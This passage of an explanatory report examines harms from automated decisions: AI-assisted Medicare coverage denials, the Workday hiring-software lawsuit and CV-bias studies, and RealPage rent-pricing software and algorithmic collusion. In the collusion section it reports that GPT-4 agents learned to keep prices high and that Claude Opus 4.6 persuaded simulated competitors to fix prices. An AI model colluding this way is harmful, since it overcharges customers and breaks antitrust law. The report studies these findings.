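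The insurers' reply is that software guides and clinicians decide. An Optum spokesperson, quoted in Becker’s' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said that nH Predict helps to inform families and providers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. (Optum is the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth.)

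The workload does not obviously contradict this. naviHealth had about 122 medical directors in early 2026. If that many doctors had issued all 74,500 refusals in 2022, each would have issued two or three per working day, which leaves time to read the files. But the estimate omits the requests they approved, the stays they cut short and their work for other insurers.

Shorter stays may also do less harm than expected. The subcommittee acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Most of that research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose.

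### What appeals can and cannot show

In September 2026, social media posts claimed that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traced the posts to a nearly three-year-old lawsuit. According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed. Because few patients appeal, that is very different from a 90% error rate across all the AI's decisions.

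Suppose that an insurer denies care to 1,000 patients, 10 appeal and 9 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, 9 of those denials were wrong and 1 was right. Nobody has reviewed the other 990, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 999, an error rate of 0.9% to 99.9%. In general, if *N* patients are denied care, *a* appeal and *w* win, the number of wrong denials is between *w* and *N* − (*a* − *w*).

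More appeals would narrow the range only slightly. Across Medicare Advantage, patients appealed fewer than 10% of denied requests in 2022. Even if 100 of the 1,000 patients had appealed and 90 had won, the number of wrong denials could be from 90 to 990.

Patients choose whether to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate may not match the error rate across all denials. Patients with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal, which would make the estimate too high. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill or confused to appeal, which would bias it in the other direction.

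A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong, either. The doctor may have sent in records that were missing the first time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* also points out that an insurer may prefer to give in, because if it upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there lowers the plan's public quality rating. So even the minimum of 9 assumes that the reversed denials were wrong.

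Insurers can also lower the reversal rate without improving their decisions overall. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, so that the company could act on them earlier. The stated aim was to make the correct decision the first time. But if an insurer corrected only the denials that patients were likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while other patients' denials stood.

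A better method is to have independent doctors review a sample of all denials. The federal health department's inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of the 1,000 denials in the example above would be wrong, and 9 of the 10 patients who appealed could still have won. If the same rate applied to UnitedHealthcare's post-acute refusals in 2022, about 9,700 would have been wrong, but this is only an illustration because the sample covered many insurers and all kinds of care.

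UnitedHealth audited its medical policies in 2026 and found minor problems with how it develops them. The audit did not evaluate how the company applies those policies, as Parduhn (2026) notes in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

### Laws about who makes the denial

Several states have responded by requiring a human to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

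These laws would have done little for Lokken. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and the large insurers say their doctors already make every medical denial. A doctor's signature also doesn't show how carefully the doctor read the file. Guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a similar problem. In February 2024 CMS told insurers that AI may help predict a patient's length of stay but that coverage must depend on the individual's circumstances. The subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the doctor.

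### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare rarely required approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private technology companies handle the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI.

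Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that AI companies' pay depends on requests for care that do not lead to a paid claim. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. That penalty is weak if few patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage.

The programme had problems from the start. Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that about 1,000 pages of them show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and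 Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials say that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first measured results in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises their findings for the first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, while use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

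This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Senate figures, because it has a comparison group and the drop appeared only in the services that WISeR covers. CMS would count the drop as a success, since it chose procedures that often bring patients little benefit. But some patients do benefit from them, and how many of those patients went without cannot be determined from the fall in use. The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission, because no state tried the same programme with human reviewers alone.

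## Job applicants screened out by shared software

There is little direct evidence of harm from screening software in real hiring, partly because rejected applicants often get a two-line email or no reply and cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that has not reached trial and from experiments in which researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in the applicant's name or in who wrote them.

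### From keywords to language models

The oldest screening tools follow fixed rules. An employer might require a nursing licence or the phrase "project management", and the software removes every application without it. These filters make crude mistakes, such as removing someone who wrote "ran projects".

Some screening tools grade applications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one such tool, Candidate Skills Match, made by the software company Workday. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, assesses how well they match, and shows the employer a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

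Other tools use machine learning to identify which applicants an employer has preferred, and they can pick up the employer's prejudices. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that was trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) mentions video interview software whose personality ratings varied with candidates' glasses and video backgrounds.

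Employers can now also ask a general-purpose language model to score a CV against the job description. The model handles unusual wording far better than a keyword filter, but nobody can inspect the rule behind its scores.

Any of these tools can keep applicants out without formally rejecting them. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the ranking eliminates the other 370. The tool works as an automated decision system for those 370 people and as a decision-support system for the 30 whose applications are read.

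### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within an hour of his application and outside business hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a model could have inferred his race from it.

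Mobley's case against Workday was complicated because Workday was not the employer that turned him down, and American discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But she let Mobley argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its tools the traditional job of rejecting applicants. She distinguished Workday's software, which was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process", from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet is not liable.

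The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin found bias plausible partly because of the number and speed of the rejections.

A hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of bias. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. By a rough calculation, someone with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 probability of failing 100 times in a row. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability is 13%, and plenty of people apply for jobs they are unlikely to get, especially while employers are hiring less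 overall.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might need to be notified. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people uninformed.

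The 1.1 billion figure doesn't measure the scale of the harm, because it counts applications rather than people and includes applications from people under 40 and to employers that never switched on the AI features. More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The plaintiffs have since won most of the legal arguments. In March 2026 Lin ruled that applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim for lack of detail but allowed an amended version of the complaint. In June she refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). On 14 September the plaintiffs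 asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Workday's defence

Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, since they choose which features to switch on and can ignore the results. In UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*, the company's chief responsibility officer, Kelly Trindel, says its AI "is not designed to automatically reject candidates". Even if this is true, it may not help the 370 people at the bottom of the list. How much it helps Workday depends on what recruiters do with a "low" grade, which probably varies between employers.

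The company also told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That rules out direct discrimination on those traits but not disparate impact, because other details can reveal them. A graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age, and the plaintiffs allege that gaps in employment can point to an illness such as cancer.

Workday's best arguments are about evidence. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its November filings, Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case did not include it. If that description is fair, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their case, because a disparate-impact claim needs a measured difference between groups and proof that the practice caused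 it. However, Workday and its customers hold most of the missing information. Workday conceded in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with their consent, look up the grade an applicant had received.

According to the filings, the plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not, and they reported rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference. People joined the lawsuit because employers kept turning them down, so they would report rejections from nearly everyone, whatever the software did. A better test would compare the software's grades for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications for the same jobs, using graduation year to estimate age, and then check how often employers interviewed people with low grades.

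### Same CV, different name

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing the name on a CV and leaving the rest alone. They have tested human recruiters this way for decades, so the model's results can be compared with theirs. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

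Language models' biases are about as large, but often in the opposite direction. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned details. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

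In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between job candidates. Each model received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Most also tended to pick whichever candidate came first. When the models rated each CV separately, the advantage for women was negligible.

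Those two results are compatible. If two CVs are equally good, even a tiny preference can decide between them every time. Real candidates usually differ in ways that matter more, so tests that force a choice between equal CVs exaggerate how often a small bias would deny someone a job.

A test can also make a model look fairer than it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate removed the bias in simplified tests. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12% in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

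Not every kind of model shows this bias. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text resembles a job description, and found that they favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. An employer therefore can't safely assume that an AI tool will reproduce familiar human prejudices, or that its developers have trained them away, and has to test the tool with the same instructions it uses in hiring. The audits provide little evidence about Mobley's case, because they tested different software and varied race and gender, whereas the collective action concerns age.

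### CVs written by models

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and this may help them for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before these tools were common and had several language models write their own versions. They then asked the models to compare these versions with the originals. The models mostly chose their own text, even when the researchers controlled for its quality.

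The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Simple countermeasures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing reduced the bias by more than half.

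This is a simulation, and nobody knows how many real applicants have lost an interview this way. Those who did would probably have no legal claim, since people who write their own CVs are not a protected group. Applicants can protect themselves by having a language model write their CVs, but they have to guess which one the employer uses.

### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Many employers may use the same screening tool, so its mistakes can shut a qualified applicant out of many jobs at once, even if it makes fewer mistakes than human recruiters do. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects such people with probability 0.3. If the employers judge independently, the probability that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. If they all rely on one system that gives the same answer every time, the probability is 0.3.

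The error rate is the same in both cases, but the errors fall on different people. For 1,000 qualified people who each apply to all ten employers, the expected results are:

| | Ten independent judgements | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People all ten employers accept | 28 | 700 |
| People all ten employers reject | 0.006 | 300 |

An audit of any single employer would find nothing unusual about the shared system. The 300 people it shuts out would see ten unrelated companies reject them and naturally conclude that they were not good enough.

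Real hiring falls between these two extremes. Recruiters are never fully independent, because they share prejudices and read the same CV with the same gaps in it. Employers that share a vendor can also get different answers. Candidate Skills Match grades each application against a particular job posting, so one person can be "low" for one job and "strong" for another. Even a few independent employers greatly reduce the chance that an applicant is rejected everywhere. If five of the ten share a system and the other five judge for themselves, the probability of ten rejections falls to 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400.

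In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Many other companies treated the same applicants more fairly. If every company used a system that discriminated as much as the worst fifth did, applicants would have no fairer company to apply to. On the other hand, testing one shared system and ordering one correction is much easier for a regulator than reforming thousands of recruiters.

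Researchers call the shared use of one system algorithmic monoculture. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not wrong anybody, but that the same arbitrary rule applied across a whole field wrongs the people it excludes, because it closes off so many opportunities at once. This holds even if those people have no race, sex or age in common, in which case discrimination law does not help them.

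Shared hiring software can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that hire from the same pool. Each does better by switching to an algorithm that is more accurate than its own recruiters. But once both have switched, they overlook the same good candidates, and under some conditions they hire worse people overall than if both had kept their recruiters. Even then, neither firm gains by switching back alone.

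*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure the effect on individuals, which it calls outcome homogenization. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no homogenization. In the example of ten employers sharing one system, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.3¹⁰, or about 51,000. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio, while building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

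The effect appears in real data, though the best evidence comes from outside hiring. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech on 11 datasets. Every available system misclassified some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than it would if their errors were independent. When a company improved its system, the improvement rarely helped with those inputs.

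Buying software from different vendors may therefore protect applicants less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, correlated errors produced some of the effects that the theory of monoculture predicts. To find out how often the same software screens out a real applicant at several employers, researchers would need a vendor's records of people who applied to several of its customers, including the grade each application received and whether an interview followed.

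## Rents set by pricing software

Landlords who share a pricing tool can gain a great deal when it raises rents everywhere, because tenants then have nowhere cheaper to go. Renters, states and the federal government have accused the Texas company RealPage of making this possible. Its two main pricing products suggest rents for about 3 million American flats. No court has decided whether these products raised rents unlawfully, but economists have estimated an overcharge of $25 to $70 a month per flat.

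### From rivals' leases to a daily rent

Much of what is public about the software comes from the amended complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes internal documents and sworn testimony, but government lawyers chose the quotations to win a case, and RealPage has not admitted the allegations.

The dispute centres on RealPage's YieldStar software and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Every night, landlords who used either product sent RealPage private records of the rent on each signed lease after discounts, the length of the lease, renewals, applications and future vacancies. Listing websites show only asking rents for new leases. RealPage also drew on its other products, which held records on more than 16 million homes, and called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about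 rents and occupancy.

According to the complaint, the software turned these records into a rent as follows:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained AIRM's machine learning models on millions of leases to predict supply and demand. It then used the same models for every client. (YieldStar skipped this step.)
2. Every night, the software forecast how many flats of each type a building would let, and checked whether lettings were on target.
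3. It used signed leases at similar buildings nearby to find the lowest and highest local rents. It never recommended a rent below the lowest, but it could go above the highest.
4. It estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each price, and how far the rent could rise without missing the target. If rivals' rents had gone up, it recommended an increase even when the landlord's own flats were letting as planned.
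5. The next morning a manager accepted or changed the recommendation. The software then priced each flat separately, allowing for such things as its view and how many other leases would end at the same time.

Competitors' private data could also affect the last step, so a manager who rejected every recommendation might still charge rents that partly reflected that data.

The software sometimes did not recommend rent cuts that an ordinary landlord would have made. In 2023 one owner complained that AIRM was recommending rent increases at a building with too many empty flats, while rents nearby were falling. A RealPage executive replied that the model would recommend the highest price that did not affect demand.

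### Making it easy to say yes

Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but to reject one they had to give a written business reason to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss.

RealPage also urged landlords to switch on "auto-accept", which let the software change rents without anyone reviewing them, rather than only recommend changes. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, which on a $1,500 flat allows a rise of $45 in a day and $120 in a week. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords switch the feature on with the limits at zero, so that the advisers would only have to argue about the limits later.

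Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords set 40% to 50% of rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation, and more than 85% within 5%. The Justice Department treats both figures as signs of strong influence, but the second is weak evidence. Rents seldom move much from day to day, so a manager who had never seen the recommendation would often come within 5% of it ($75 on a rent of $1,500). The first figure also means that managers set at least half of rents more than 1% away from the recommendation, though often only slightly.

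### When a higher rent pays

Suppose a landlord with 100 flats is thinking of raising the rent from $1,500 to $1,600. The result depends on what its rivals do.

| Landlord's rent | Rivals | Flats let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | keep rents down | 97 | $145,500 |
| $1,600 | also raise rents | 93 | $148,800 |
| $1,600 | keep rents down | 85 | $136,000 |

The rise earns an extra $3,300 a month if rivals follow and loses $9,500 if they don't. If *q* is the probability that they follow, the rise pays on average only when

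148,800*q* + 136,000(1 − *q*) > 145,500,

which means that *q* must be above about 74%. A landlord that has to guess will usually leave the rent alone. Shared software makes the rise a better bet, because it can detect from signed leases that rivals have moved and because it is giving those rivals similar advice. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the product, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

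The tenants lose more than the landlord gains. Tenants in the 93 occupied flats together pay an extra $9,300 a month, and four flats that would otherwise have been rented stand empty.

However, if the rivals raise their rents and this landlord stays at $1,500, it might fill all 100 flats and collect even more, $150,000. Members of every cartel face this temptation to undercut the others, and many cartels collapse because of it. Software that never recommends less than the lowest local rent, and makes managers justify every departure from its advice, would help landlords resist.

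### Estimates of the overcharge

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made the most careful attempt to measure the effect, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, and combined this with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They then estimated how tenants choose between buildings, and used this to calculate the rents landlords would charge if each cared only about its own profit, and the rents they would charge if users of the same software maximised their profits together. The second set fitted actual rents better, and was about $25 a month per flat higher than the first.

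In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this method in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. It put the average overcharge at $70 a month for flats priced with such software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. In Atlanta, where many landlords used the software, the average was $181 a month. The council assumed that landlords were coordinating, rather than testing for it again, and calculated the cost, so its larger estimate does not independently confirm the earlier, smaller one.

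RealPage says its data has historically pushed rents lower (The Real Deal, 2025). Defenders of such software also argue that it finds the market price faster than a manager with a spreadsheet, and that rents are high because America has too few homes.

Calder-Wang and Kim's results partly support the first argument. Landlords with the software cut rents more readily in downturns and filled more flats as a result. In booms they raised rents more than other landlords and accepted more vacancies. An efficient pricing tool would do the same, so the researchers needed a further test to separate efficiency from coordination. That test is reliable only if their model of how tenants choose is accurate.

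The argument about shortage is also largely right. Seventy dollars is less than 5% of a $1,500 rent, and American rents rose by more than 10% in 2021 alone, so even by the White House estimate, other causes account for most of the increase. But a shortage doesn't rule out coordination, and it makes tenants easier to overcharge because they have few alternatives.

It is also hard to say how much landlords would have coordinated without the software. They had long telephoned one another to compare rents, and the complaint describes plenty of direct contact. At a user meeting that RealPage organised in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords told one another in the online chat what renewal increases and discounts they planned. One asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" and added a smiley face.

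### The federal case

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. In January 2025 they expanded the suit to include large landlords that together ran over 1.3 million homes, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data and to use the software to align their rents. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, of which RealPage claimed at least 80%.

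RealPage settled in November 2025. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported a federal judge's approval the following May. The company admitted no wrongdoing and, as Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) notes, paid no penalty. It did have to change its product. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

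| | Before, as alleged | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' private data in the nightly calculation | Central to it | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training models | Recent private leases | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Limits based on local rents | Firm at the bottom, loose at the top | Equally loose in both directions, by a margin the landlord sets |
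| Auto-accept | On by default limits | Each landlord sets its own limits |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the order lasts for seven unless the government ends it early.

RealPage expects the order to "bless" the legality of its products, according to The Real Deal. Critics fear that it will, and one told Common Dreams that the settlement was a "sham" because fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The order makes it harder for a landlord to know what its rivals are actually charging, which should lower the *q* in the example above. But it does not stop competing landlords from using the same models, and asking rents are public.

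Several landlords have settled with the federal government too. The largest, Greystar, manages more than 820,000 homes and also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, agreed in July 2026 to stop using any pricing product that relies on other companies' private data, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

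### What renters and states have won

Renters have recovered far more money than governments have. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved class action settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented a home in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, and the deadline for claims is 29 January 2027. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of landlords that are paying, but not RealPage. The landlords all deny wrongdoing.

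The settlement is small compared with the estimated harm. Divided among 3 million flats, it comes to about $120 each before lawyers' fees, while an overcharge of $25 a month over the same seven years would total more than $2,000 per flat. Settling may still have been a reasonable bargain for the renters, since they might have lost at trial, but the size of the settlement doesn't show how much they were overcharged.

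State cases continue. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia has settled with several landlords, including two that agreed to pay a total of $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). The District's case against RealPage was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

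### High prices without an agreement

RealPage's software pooled data from many landlords. Economists also worry that even if firms share no data and each uses its own program, the programs could learn from experience to avoid unprofitable price wars.

The classic demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They had two simulated firms set prices again and again, each with a simple program that used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score, *Q*(*s*, *p*), for charging price *p* in situation *s*, where the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. After each round it updates the score:

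*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [profit + δ × best score available in the new situation].

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. At first the program tries many prices at random, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest score.

Although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. A cartel needs this kind of retaliation to keep its members from undercutting. A landlord who expects it from rivals has much less reason to keep its rent at $1,500 and fill all 100 flats.

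The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price a day, that would take centuries, though a firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand. With four firms instead of two, the gain fell to a little over half. RealPage's products instead forecast demand from data, so the simulations are not evidence about rents.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. They could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the rest in other ways, so they used the adoption rate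 across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

In the 2020 working paper, adopting pricing software raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs were gradually learning not to undercut each other. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so drivers would have paid perhaps a few cents more per litre.

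The comparison with local monopolies is the most persuasive part. If the software only found better prices, a station with no competitors should also have profited from it. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for rents, although the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it worked.

Language models learn to avoid price wars much faster than Q-learning programs because their training text already describes price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. The copies reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the instructions affected prices considerably. Prices were lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases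 sales. Both versions of the prompt told the model to pursue long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The models' written plans often cited the risk of starting a price war.

Newer models sometimes collude openly, unlike the GPT-4 agents, which left no messages agreeing on prices. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending machine business, had written to its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices. If people had done this, a court would find the case easy, because the messages are an agreement.

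### A law built around agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A landlord that notices a rival's higher rent and raises its own breaks no law, even if every landlord in town does the same and tenants pay as much as they would to a cartel. The rule makes sense when people set prices, since no court could order a business to ignore its competitors' prices, but it works badly when software can track every rival's rents and respond overnight.

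The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) pointed out that the government's original complaint against RealPage did not expressly allege an agreement on price, either among the landlords or between any of them and RealPage. The complaint used "recommendation" or a variant more than 125 times. RealPage had a separate contract with each landlord, an arrangement lawyers call a hub and spokes, with RealPage as the hub. To prove a price-fixing conspiracy among the landlords, a plaintiff normally also needs to show a "rim", an understanding that connects the landlords to one another. The government relied instead on the contracts, in which landlords agreed to hand over private data and use the software.

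An antitrust claim over pricing software may fail if the software does not pool competitors' data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over pricing software that several hotels had each bought. The guests did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another, and the court found that buying it did not restrain trade.

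Some legislators have therefore targeted the software directly. In 2024, San Francisco banned landlords from using rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City also passed bans. New York became the first state to pass one in October 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, is broader but milder. It covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry and makes it easier to sue over them. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban in 2025, partly because it might have taken away useful tools. RealPage sued Berkeley, which had passed its own ban, and New York State, arguing that the constitution protects advice about rents as speech.

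New York's law applies to software that collects and analyses information from two or more landlords. It would not cover two landlords who each bought a separate program that learned on its own, as Calvano's programs did, that undercutting the other landlord is unprofitable.

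## Jobs lost to work handed over to AI

Software that sets rents also takes over part of a manager's job, and Michigan's unemployment agency laid off a third of its staff when it brought in MiDAS. National data for the United States so far show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show that fewer young people are getting into the occupations whose tasks AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

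### The evidence in 2021

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2021 that AI was already doing harm, and gave job losses as one example. The best evidence at the time came from his own research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied nearly all the vacancies that American employers posted online between 2010 and 2018. This was before chatbots, when "AI" mostly meant machine learning for tasks such as recognising images.

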